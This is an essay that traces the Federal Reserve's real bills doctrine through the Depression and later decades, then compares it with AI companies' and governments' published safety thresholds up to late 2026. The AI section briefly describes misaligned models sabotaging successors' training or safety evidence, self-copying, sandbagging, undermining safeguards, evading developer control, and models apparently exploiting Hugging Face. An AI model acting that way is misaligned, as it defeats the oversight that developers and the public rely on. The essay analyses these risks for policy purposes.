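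The Fed of 1930 and 1931 resembles Sargent's government in that it never bought enough securities to find out what large purchases would do. But it doesn't fit his definition exactly, because Sargent's government correctly predicts the results of its own policy, and few Fed officials seem to have predicted how deep the Depression would be. Their theory let them explain a slump of any depth afterwards, which is much easier than predicting it. The mathematical results also describe where beliefs end up after a long time, whereas the economic collapse lasted less than four years. The models explain well how a false belief can survive when nobody runs the experiment that would test it, but the vagueness of the Fed's predictions probably mattered as much.

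### Justified error or failure to look

Perhaps the officials were reasonable people working with the knowledge of their time. Hetzel and colleagues, though severe critics of the real bills doctrine, provide much of the support for this view. They argue that nobody in the Depression had a clear concept of a banking system whose deposits rest on reserves created by the central bank, and date the first explicit account to Friedman and Schwartz's 1963 book. Officials saw the Reserve Banks as storehouses for reserves that member banks had deposited in gold. Money not backed by gold had a terrible record, most recently in Europe's hyperinflations after the First World War. No independent central bank had ever issued such money and kept its value stable.

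Sargent gives another reason for leniency. He argues that under metallic money, the price level and the money supply varied too little for people to discover the quantity theory, except from unusual episodes. The bankers who handed down the real bills doctrine had lived mostly under metallic money.

This is a good defence against the charge that officials should have known modern monetary theory. But a belief that was reasonable to adopt can be unreasonable to leave unchecked. An error is justified if officials consulted the evidence within reach and were misled by it, but not if they ignored evidence that took little effort to get compared with the harm they could do by being wrong.

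Much of the evidence was available in 1931, including price indexes and the bank data needed to calculate the money stock. Besides his own, Currie knew of only two serious attempts to calculate it, neither of which went beyond 1926. The figures did have flaws, and Snyder distrusted the demand deposit data because they contained so many classification errors. But these flaws were hardly a reason not to calculate a money series and use it cautiously.

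Fed officials looked at prices but misread them through a theory that many respected economists shared, so this part of their mistake is closer to a justified error. With the money stock, their mistake was failing to look. As the M = PQ calculation shows, the figures for 1930 and 1931 might not have changed their minds, but the earlier figures might have. Currie argued that if Harrison had measured money instead of credit in 1928, when production was rising faster than the money stock, his own logic would have led him to a very different policy. Officials who knew how slowly money had grown before the crash would also have found it harder to call the slump a correction of earlier excess.

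Federal Reserve officials are most open to blame for not testing their belief that extra money could not help. Irving Fisher and other economists had argued the opposite for years, some of them before Congress. The Fed could have bought securities on a large scale and reversed the purchase by selling them, and a shortage of gold did not become an urgent worry until September 1931. Officials feared new speculation, but prices were falling almost everywhere. Their failure to test the belief is much harder to excuse by the summer of 1931, after a banking panic and two years of falling prices, than in early 1930, when they could reasonably have expected an ordinary recession.

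## Who dissented, and how the doctrine ended

Carl Snyder, the New York Reserve Bank's general statistician, asked for aggressive purchases of securities in September 1930 and was still asking two years later. Most Fed officials thought this remedy useless, and Snyder had little effect on policy despite his decade of data on money and prices and his direct access to George Harrison.

### The statistician at the New York Fed

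Snyder was a self-taught former newspaper reporter who joined the Bank in 1920. His main work was measuring the terms in the equation of exchange, MV = PT, which earned him the presidency of the American Statistical Association in 1928. Hetzel and colleagues report that he found the volume of trade grew by about 4 percent a year and the velocity of bank deposits had no long-run trend. Since P = MV/T, money has to grow by about 4 percent a year to keep prices level, and Snyder proposed this as a rule.

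In September 1930 Snyder told the Bank's officers that member banks' credit had barely changed since 1928 and had fallen since 1929. He wanted the Fed to fight this "deflation" by buying more government securities. In April 1932, with the large purchase programme under way, he wrote that markets would support it if they were sure the Fed would buy "until the tide turns". Harrison declared the programme complete in August. On 13 September Snyder wrote that buying should continue if the Bank wanted fewer people out of work that winter. The Bank's senior officers met the same day to discuss when to start selling.

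Hetzel and colleagues blame his failure mainly on his theory. In the 1920s he measured money by bank deposits. In 1930 he switched to bank credit, because he thought speculation had made the deposit figures "artificial" and credit matched the price level better. But officials who believed in the real bills doctrine already thought in terms of credit, and regarded the Fed as only one influence on it. Harrison could agree that credit had shrunk but reply that nobody wanted to borrow. He would have found it harder to answer a claim that the public's money was disappearing and that the Fed could replace it.

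Snyder also had no account of how a shortage of money causes unemployment. He had found that velocity and trade rise and fall together, so their effects on prices cancel out. On that view, a 10 percent fall in money lowers prices by 10 percent and leaves output unchanged, which makes it hard to see why buying securities would create jobs. At the Chicago conference of January 1932, he explained depressions much as his opponents did and said that cheap money could not start a recovery by itself.

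All this explains why Snyder's argument was weak, but perhaps not why it failed. Even his credit figures supported buying, since by his own rule two years without growth would have left credit 7 or 8 percent too low. The economist George Garvy suggests that Snyder lacked influence. Garvy thinks it faded after the mid-1920s, until Snyder was a kind of "intellectual in residence". Benjamin Strong had told Snyder in 1923 that the Bank's job was credit, not prices. But Strong's biographer lists Snyder among the economists who influenced Strong most. One way to tell whether Snyder failed because of his weak argument or his lack of influence is to look at critics who had a better theory and even less authority.

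### The price-stability bills

Irving Fisher had such a theory and took it to Congress. He and other members of the Stable Money Associations, which campaigned for steady prices, persuaded Representative James Strong of Kansas (no relation to Benjamin) to introduce a bill in 1926. It would have required the Fed to use all its powers to promote "stability in the price level". Politicians from farm states were sympathetic, because farmers had suffered badly when prices fell in 1921. The House Committee on Banking and Currency spent 18 days on its second set of hearings on the idea, published as *Stabilization* (1928).

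In *The Rules Versus Discretion Debate Over Monetary Policy in the 1920s*, Hetzel finds that the bill's supporters mostly wanted to preserve what they saw as the New York Fed's existing policy. They believed that Benjamin Strong had kept prices fairly steady since 1922 by stabilising bank reserves, and they wanted a law so that this policy would not depend on who held his job.

In his 1926 testimony, Strong used charts to explain how bank deposits rest on reserves. If banks keep $1 of reserves for every $10 of deposits, and the public holds $1 of currency for every $5 of deposits, then each dollar of gold or Fed credit supports $3.33 of deposits. He added that Fed credit could serve as this base just as well as gold. Given this testimony, Hetzel and colleagues' later claim that nobody in the Depression had a clear concept of such a system seems too strong, at least for New York.

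Strong also described how hoarding would lower prices. He imagined a country with $50 of currency per person, $10 of it kept "up the chimney". If a shock to confidence led people to hide another $15 each, the money in active use would drop from $40 to $25 per person, and "doubtless prices would fall". Something like this happened after 1930, when frightened depositors withdrew their money as cash.

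Strong did not conclude that the Fed should have a legal duty to keep prices stable. He took hoarding as proof that the Fed's control over prices was imprecise, and he feared that Congress would attack it whenever it missed the target. Fisher recalled him saying, apparently in the spring of 1928, "Don't compel me to do what I am doing." Strong died that October. Hetzel concludes that events proved supporters of the price-stability bill right about the danger of relying on one man.

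The bill might not have changed the outcome, though. By March 1928 its sponsor had softened the 1926 version, which would have been harder to evade. According to *Arguments in the Negative*, the new version put "a stable gold standard" first and called for a more stable dollar only "so far as such purposes may be accomplished" by monetary means. An official who believed that money could not raise prices in a slump could have obeyed that law in 1930 without buying anything.

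### Currie and the telegram of 1932

Unlike Snyder, Lauchlin Currie had a data series for the money stock and a theory in which the Fed was responsible for it, but he was a young Harvard economist with no position at the Fed. In January 1932 he and two colleagues, Paul Ellsworth and Harry White, wrote a memorandum on the crisis. Historians later found evidence that it influenced a telegram sent to President Herbert Hoover that month from the Chicago conference. Twenty-four economists signed the telegram, asking for bold open market purchases, public works and other measures to restore confidence. Fisher was one of its six drafters. Snyder had asked for purchases in private but took no public position on policy at the conference.

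The Fed began buying about four weeks later, but the economists probably had little influence on the decision. Congress had just relaxed the collateral rules, and many of its members wanted to go much further. On 13 April, the day after the Fed considered its larger programme, a House subcommittee was holding hearings on a bill for "increasing and stabilizing the price level" (*Stabilization of Commodity Prices*, 1932).

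Currie's 1934 book did not convert the doctrine's defenders either. Benjamin Anderson, who had been chief economist of Chase Bank, understood its argument. In a 1935 review, he wrote that Currie wanted to control the quantity of money, whereas he was concerned with the quality of money and credit. Figures showing how far the quantity had fallen were little use in persuading Anderson, because he thought quantity was the wrong thing to control.

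Fisher and Currie persuaded the Fed no better than Snyder did, so Snyder's faulty theory cannot fully explain his failure. Authority alone was not enough either. Harrison held the most powerful post in the System in 1930 and still failed to get the purchases he wanted. In April 1932, under pressure from Congress, officials with authority did get them, but they let the programme lapse once banks had ample excess reserves, because by their own theory they had done their part. Authority was apparently enough to start large purchases, but continuing them would have required a different theory.

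### Twelve banks with the same gauges

A system of twelve partly independent banks seems well suited to catching mistakes. Eichengreen says this structure encouraged competing doctrines, and the Reserve Banks did disagree in 1930. Early in June, a small majority of officials supported buying up to $25 million of securities a week for two weeks. Late that month, Harrison proposed continuing the purchases, but the five-member executive committee rejected his proposal four to one, according to Anderson, the Philadelphia Fed's historian.

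Consulting several people improves a decision only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose each of a committee's five members has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 68 percent of the time. If all five rely on the same gauge, they are right or wrong together, and the committee does no better than one member. If each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of five independent members will be right just 32 percent of the time, which is worse than one member alone. In 1930 most of the governors used the same gauges and many held the same theory, so adding more of them to the committee was unlikely to help.

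The two sides also disagreed less than one would think from the vote. Harrison proposed $25 million a week, a quarter of the pace the Fed adopted in April 1932, and he did not offer a rival theory of money. In a 2022 history of the Fed, Hetzel argues that New York kept its dominant position, and that Harrison himself thought money was easy in 1931 and 1932. If Hetzel is right, moving power back to New York would have made less difference than Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz believed.

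A single Reserve Bank also could not easily test its ideas by buying securities, because money spent in one district soon flowed to the others. W. Randolph Burgess of the New York Fed later wrote that the country's credit "is all one pool". Each Reserve Bank could, however, decide how freely to make emergency loans to its own banks, which is why historians can use Mississippi to compare lending policies.

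The Reserve Banks' independence did make it easier for them to refuse to help one another. Wheelock cites research on the crisis of early 1933, when the New York Reserve Bank lost 61 percent of its gold in five weeks while the System lost 18 percent. The Chicago Reserve Bank refused to buy government securities from New York. The Board did not compel other Reserve Banks to lend to New York until 7 March, after Roosevelt had closed the country's banks.

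### New laws and new officials

Roosevelt changed monetary policy without waiting for the Fed to change its mind. As Eichengreen describes it, he let someone other than the central bank make policy until he had reorganised the bank. He cut the dollar's link to gold in 1933, and in January 1934 set a new gold price of $35 an ounce, 69 percent above the old one. Large amounts of gold flowed into the country and the money stock grew rapidly, although the Fed itself bought almost nothing from 1934 until 1941.

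The Fed did buy securities in the months before that. Anderson reports that by early autumn 1933 most officials saw no need to add to bank reserves, but they agreed to continue buying for a while, mainly to show their cooperation with the government's recovery programme.

Congress meanwhile made it harder for a Reserve Bank to opt out of purchases. Under the Banking Act of 1933, a Reserve Bank that declined to join one had to explain why to the Board. The Act of 1935 made participation compulsory and gave the twelve Reserve Banks only five votes on the open market committee, against seven for the Board. It also let Roosevelt choose the whole Board. He kept only two of the old members, the chairman, Marriner Eccles, and one other, and he had appointed both himself.

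These changes removed the people and the veto points that had blocked purchases in 1930. But Eccles also doubted that the Fed could do much in a slump. Romer and Romer trace the saying "one cannot push a string" to his testimony before Congress in 1935. It means that easy money can't force anyone to borrow.

### The reserve requirements of 1936–37

By late 1935 banks held more than $3 billion of reserves above the legal minimum. Anderson finds that officials agreed on keeping money easy because unemployment was still high, but worried that they could not restrain a future boom, since banks with so much spare cash had no need to borrow from the Fed. They doubled reserve requirements in three steps during 1936 and 1937. For the large New York and Chicago banks, the requirement on demand deposits rose from 13 to 26 percent.

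The officials assumed that banks did not want their excess reserves. A hypothetical bank with $100 million of demand deposits and $30 million of reserves would have $17 million to spare under a 13 percent reserve requirement, but only $4 million under a 26 percent requirement. If the bank had no use for the spare money, the increase would do no harm. But if its managers remembered 1933 and wanted a $10 million cushion against a run, the bank would be $6 million short and would have to sell bonds or call in loans.

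In January 1931 the governors had taken New York banks' extra reserves as a sign that credit was too easy, and the new Board had made the same assumption in 1936. By March 1937 government bond prices were falling. The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, blamed the new reserve requirements and interrupted a meeting of the open market committee to demand action. Fed officials at first denied the connection, but in April Eccles told them that the increases had "drastically" cut excess reserves and disturbed the bond market. A severe recession began that year. Economists disagree about how much the requirements contributed to it, because the Treasury was also keeping new gold from adding to bank reserves and the government was cutting its deficit.

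### How real bills lost its hold

In Hetzel and colleagues' account, two events after the Second World War damaged the real bills doctrine more than the Depression had. During the war, banks had bought large amounts of government debt, which financed no trade. According to the doctrine, credit backed by this debt should have collapsed after the war and brought back deflation and depression, but no collapse occurred.

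The First World War had seemed to support the doctrine, and someone who had lived through only that war could reasonably have drawn the wrong lesson. By the end of 1919 the Fed's credit had grown almost tenfold, mostly through loans to banks, and government securities backed 95 percent of those loans. Prices then crashed in 1920–21, as a believer in the doctrine would have expected.

The other event was the inflation that followed the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950. The Fed had promised the Treasury to hold interest rates down, so it had to buy whatever government securities banks wanted to sell. Each purchase added to bank reserves, and banks expanded their loans and deposits. Eccles, by then a critic of the arrangement, called the Fed an engine of inflation. In March 1951 the Treasury released the Fed from its promise.

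The bond purchases were an unintended test, much larger than any Fed officials had been willing to run in 1930, and they took place when businesses wanted to borrow. Officials could now see that buying securities creates money. They could still argue, as many economists believed, that it would do little in a depression, when businesses don't want loans. Friedman and Schwartz argued the opposite in 1963.

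### The borrowing gauge returns

The Fed's old gauge outlasted the theory behind it. Wheelock reports that in the 1950s officials again guided policy by free reserves, which are banks' excess reserves minus what they have borrowed from the Fed. They took a high figure to mean that money was easy. Winfield Riefler, whose name economists later gave to the 1920s version of this rule, was by then an assistant to Fed chairman William McChesney Martin.

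Free reserves make tight money look easy in a slump and easy money look tight in a boom. When customers want more loans, banks use up their excess reserves and borrow from the Fed, so free reserves fall even if the Fed is adding reserves quickly. Interest rates mislead too, because a high nominal rate can be negative in real terms when inflation is fast. During the 1960s free reserves fell while money growth and inflation rose. In May 1966 Sherman Maisel, a member of the Board, told his colleagues that anyone who looked at total reserves must be "appalled at the committee's results". Wheelock concludes that much the same gauges led the Fed into deflation in the 1930s and inflation in the 1960s and 1970s.

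*The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* (Romer and Romer, 2002) takes a kinder view of the 1950s. It describes the Fed's beliefs in that decade as crude but basically sound, and those of the 1960s as more sophisticated but deeply flawed. The kinder and harsher views of the 1950s may both be correct, because a poor gauge can do little harm for years if officials' other beliefs keep them cautious and the economy is fairly calm.

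This time the Reserve Banks produced a rival theory. From 1957 Malcolm Bryan, president of the Atlanta Reserve Bank, questioned the free-reserves approach, and in 1959 he began asking for explicit targets for total reserves. D. C. Johns, president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, generally supported him. Martin opposed the idea as unworkable, and most of the committee agreed with Martin. Economists at the St. Louis bank then built better money statistics. One of them, James Meigs, published a study in 1962 that found little correlation between changes in free reserves and changes in bank deposits.

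Their independence was not entirely secure. In June 1970, after St. Louis reported that money was growing at 9 percent a year, well above the Board's figures, one governor complained that the Fed might end up with "thirteen different analytical approaches". Maisel and another governor defended competition between theories, and St. Louis kept publishing.

Wheelock credits the regional structure with sustaining this dissent. He works for the St. Louis Reserve Bank, so he is not neutral, but the contrast with 1930 supports his view. In the later dispute, the dissenters had their own research staff, data and public journal. Even so, about twenty years passed between Bryan's proposal and October 1979, when the Fed under Paul Volcker let interest rates rise far enough to slow money growth.

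### "A 4 per cent floor"

Romer and Romer find that the doctrine also survived in the 1970s, when officials faced too much inflation instead of too little spending, but many again concluded that monetary policy could not solve the problem. In May 1971 a Fed economist told the open market committee that inflation had "something like a 4 per cent floor". The chairman, Arthur Burns, wanted the government to restrain wages and prices directly. His successor, William Miller, warned in 1978 that if the administration did not act more credibly, inflation would be "left to the Federal Reserve", which would be "bad news".

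In July 1979 the staff still expected that rising unemployment would do little to reduce inflation. Volcker took over the following month, and inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s, although the country went through a deep recession. This is fairly good evidence that the officials of the 1970s had underestimated their power. Their position was more defensible than their predecessors' in 1930, since they accepted that tight money would work eventually and objected mainly to the economic damage, which did turn out to be severe.

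Officials in 1971 again believed that the Fed was powerless, but they had new reasons, and nobody was arguing from the needs of trade. Romer and Romer also see milder signs of this pessimism after the 2008 financial crisis, but they caution that it was too soon to say whether it was mistaken.

### The admission of 2002

In November 2002, almost seventy years after the collapse, Ben Bernanke apologized for the Fed's role in it. Then a member of the Board, he was speaking on 8 November at a conference in Chicago for Friedman's ninetieth birthday. He ended by telling Friedman and Schwartz, "You're right, we did it. We're very sorry," and said that thanks to them, the Fed would not do it again (Econlib 2006). He joked that he was slightly abusing his status as a Fed official, and the apology was not a formal finding by the institution.

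Bernanke (2002), in *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday*, also explained what had convinced him. Money, prices and output fell together after 1929, which does not show which caused which. Friedman and Schwartz therefore looked for occasions when monetary policy changed for reasons largely unrelated to the state of the economy. Examples are the tightening in 1928 to curb share speculation, the rate rise in October 1931 to protect gold, and the purchases in 1932 under pressure from Congress. Output and prices weakened further after the first two and began to recover after the third.

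They also compared countries. Britain left the gold standard in 1931 and its depression bottomed out in the third quarter of 1932, while France stayed on gold and didn't hit bottom until April 1935. China, which was on silver, hardly suffered in the first two years. Bernanke conceded that no single episode is conclusive, but the pattern is hard to explain if money was only responding to events.

Much of this evidence existed by 1935, but officials at the time drew other conclusions from it. Roy Young of Boston opposed the 1932 purchases as futile, and Harrison was content to end them. Bernanke had never believed in the real bills doctrine. He said he was "hooked" after reading Friedman and Schwartz as a graduate student.

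Evidence and argument seem to have changed what the next generation of economists learned far more than they changed what sitting officials believed. Congress and Roosevelt could change votes and replace people much faster, but in 1936 the new officials still treated the reserves that banks held for safety as surplus. The Fed improved its theory most when it brought in people who had studied the earlier failure but had not been responsible for it, which took decades.

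## What AI safety bodies take the danger to be

Leading AI companies publish their safety doctrines in numbered versions and usually explain the changes, whereas historians had to piece together much of the Fed's doctrine from minutes, speeches and testimony. Anyone can look up which harms a company worries about, what it measures and which results would make it act. Government testing bodies disclose less about when they would act, partly because most of them cannot stop a release.

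### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

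Another threshold covers misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety.

The remaining threshold, for automated research, is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. A doubled pace means one year brings as much progress as two years would have. If computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

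The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over a long period without much help from AI. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because progress was no faster than before.

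OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

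OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about runaway AI research, but Anthropic sets its threshold at a smaller speedup. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold could have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of AI research and misalignment. For each, the company identifies the main routes to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it, which it calls a "critical capability level". A model should cross a lower "alert threshold" before it reaches that level, which prompts a closer look. If this suggests that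 the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold.

### What the public bodies watch

The British AI Security Institute lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse among its research priorities. It also studies the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems, according to its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how well models perform simplified versions of AI research and of copying themselves onto other computers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings inform policy and talks with companies and security agencies.

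The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to assess four named risks and decide, by criteria they set in advance, whether the risk from a model is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the code and with California law, covers the same four risks.

| Body | Harms it names | What it measures | What triggers action |
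|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, runaway AI research | What models can do and tend to do, and the pace of research | Crossing a threshold calls for stronger safeguards and a public risk analysis |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | What a model could do, or help someone do | High requires safeguards before release, Critical during development |
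| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | "Early warning" tests, and its own research progress | An alert prompts review, and a critical level requires safeguards |
| EU code | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Tests and risk tiers that each company sets | A risk that the company judges unacceptable |
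| UK institute | Cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse, loss of control | Tests before and after release | No fixed trigger, since it only advises |
| US center | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical threats | Tests that companies agree to | No fixed public trigger |

Hacking is missing from Anthropic's four thresholds, although every other body in the table names it. The company still addresses the subject, handling other concerns through its usage policy and meeting legal requirements through separate documents. The four thresholds are therefore only part of Anthropic's account of the danger.

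### Shared assumptions, and where they give way

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that twelve companies have published such policies. The policies share a central element, a threshold at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. This approach rests on the theory that the danger lies in what a single model can do, that it appears at an identifiable level of capability, and that the company can detect that level in time, usually before release.

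Google DeepMind explains that it deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches no threshold, because such a model should lack the abilities that severe harm would require. This reasoning is sound if the company has thought of every important route to harm and its tests work. Even with good tests, a harm that arrived by a route nobody had listed would set off no alert. Anthropic seems aware of this, since one of the claims it defends in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

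Events in the second half of 2026 gave reason to doubt several of these assumptions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Around the same time, the company was dealing with an incident in which other OpenAI models had apparently exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

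OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed eleven days later. For two weeks, the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On 1 September it designated a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

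The framework seems to me to have worked roughly as its designers intended. After getting a reading, OpenAI treated its own uncertainty as a reason for caution and stopped expensive work. But in August the company was most worried about what a model might do during training, and a test just before release would have come too late for that danger.

Anthropic has moved furthest from the idea that danger lies in a single model. On 9 November it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the automated research threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day it told American securities regulators that the company itself had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. The second rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything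 observed in current models.

Since September, Anthropic has also published measurements of the company rather than the model. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Google DeepMind's framework similarly allows the company to use its own success in speeding up research as evidence about the relevant threshold.

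Other companies' behaviour can also change the rules. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it publicly announces the change, finds that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may consider that its release adds little risk when similar models with few safeguards are already available.

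Each company can be right that its own model adds little risk, yet the total risk can still become dangerous. Suppose one poorly protected model creates a 10 percent chance of disaster in a given year, and each similar model after it adds one percentage point. After four more companies release such models, the total is 14 percent. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own share is small, and its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparing its risk with that of other companies.

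### The danger as the law defines it

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

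The definition covers only harm from a "single incident". An AI that destroyed $1.1 billion of property in one cyberattack would meet it. If an AI defrauded two million people of $1,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that it consisted of two million small incidents. Harm that builds up over years with no identifiable incident falls outside the definition.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and later amended it to follow California's law more closely. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Lawmakers also use the amount of computing power used to train a model as a gauge of danger. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ carries systemic risk.

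OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document it wrote for regulators uses the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Companies and lawmakers largely agree on the list of dangers, but this supports the list less than it seems to, because lawmakers may have taken it from the companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Congress similarly wrote the bankers' real bills doctrine into the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. A statute is also harder to revise than a company policy such as Anthropic's, which changed four times between April and July 2026.

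### What changed, and why

The record of revisions since 2023 is unusually open, and the reasons are often candid.

| Date | Body | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Self-copying no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself | At the level first chosen, the ability did not warrant them |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for AI research | AI progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks |
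| February 2025 | UK institute | "Safety" becomes "Security" | A focus on serious risks with security implications |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion and moves nuclear risks to a research list | Persuasion does not fit the new criteria, and nuclear risks require classified study |
| June 2025 | US institute | Drops "Safety" from its name | The government wanted to promote innovation and stop limiting developers |
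| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation | Models might change beliefs and behaviour at scale |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Ends its unconditional promise to pause | The overall risk depends on several developers |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds lower "tracked" levels | Significant risks may appear below the critical levels |

Anthropic's explanation of the first change shows how provisional these lists were at the start. Anthropic had made self-copying a trigger in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it worked out what the threats were. OpenAI later moved the same ability to its research list, and the British institute still measures it.

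In Britain, at least, the work changed less than the new name suggests. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* describes work after the renaming on human influence, societal resilience and autonomous systems, as well as crime and hacking. But the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which had been part of the wider debate on AI safety. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for regulation. The renamed center, which has since changed its name again, was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

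The treatment of persuasion shows how the criteria for listing dangers affect which ones are included. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and if the company can build a test that closely follows the danger. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify and needed society-wide solutions. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI then had to put manipulation back on its list for European regulatory purposes. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

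OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the definition for the main list, and offered no evidence that the danger had shrunk. Requiring that a danger be measurable makes sense for a company that wants clear triggers, but it also means that a danger can drop off the main list because nobody has found a good test for it. OpenAI partly guards against this with its research list, which includes models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine their safeguards. It studies these dangers and takes some precautions, but hasn't set High or Critical levels for them.

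The largest change was to the rule for when Anthropic would pause. In 2023 it committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic will still delay development if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, or if all its serious rivals have strong protections and it does not.

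*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside Anthropic, says that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Critics can fairly reply that a promise is worth most when it becomes difficult to keep. I think the move mainly changes what Anthropic is willing to do alone. Its account of the danger changed less, though it now puts more weight on the industry as a whole.

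The automated research threshold is a more likely case of a doctrine changing under pressure. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and reworded it in April and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that the threshold had been reached was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The July revision made the threshold harder to meet by specifying that AI would not cross it merely by offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

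Anthropic probably moved the threshold because, as it admits, runaway research has proved very difficult to measure. There is some evidence for the more suspicious reading, that it did so because its models were getting close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. But five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for clearer evidence, and a company trying to avoid that finding would be unlikely to do so.

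### Rival accounts

The official lists draw mostly on two accounts of the danger, misuse and loss of control. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. He adds that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

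The misuse account is most convincing where attackers are held back mainly by a lack of skill. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to new biological and chemical weapons. The account is less convincing for nuclear weapons because, as OpenAI notes, a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply.

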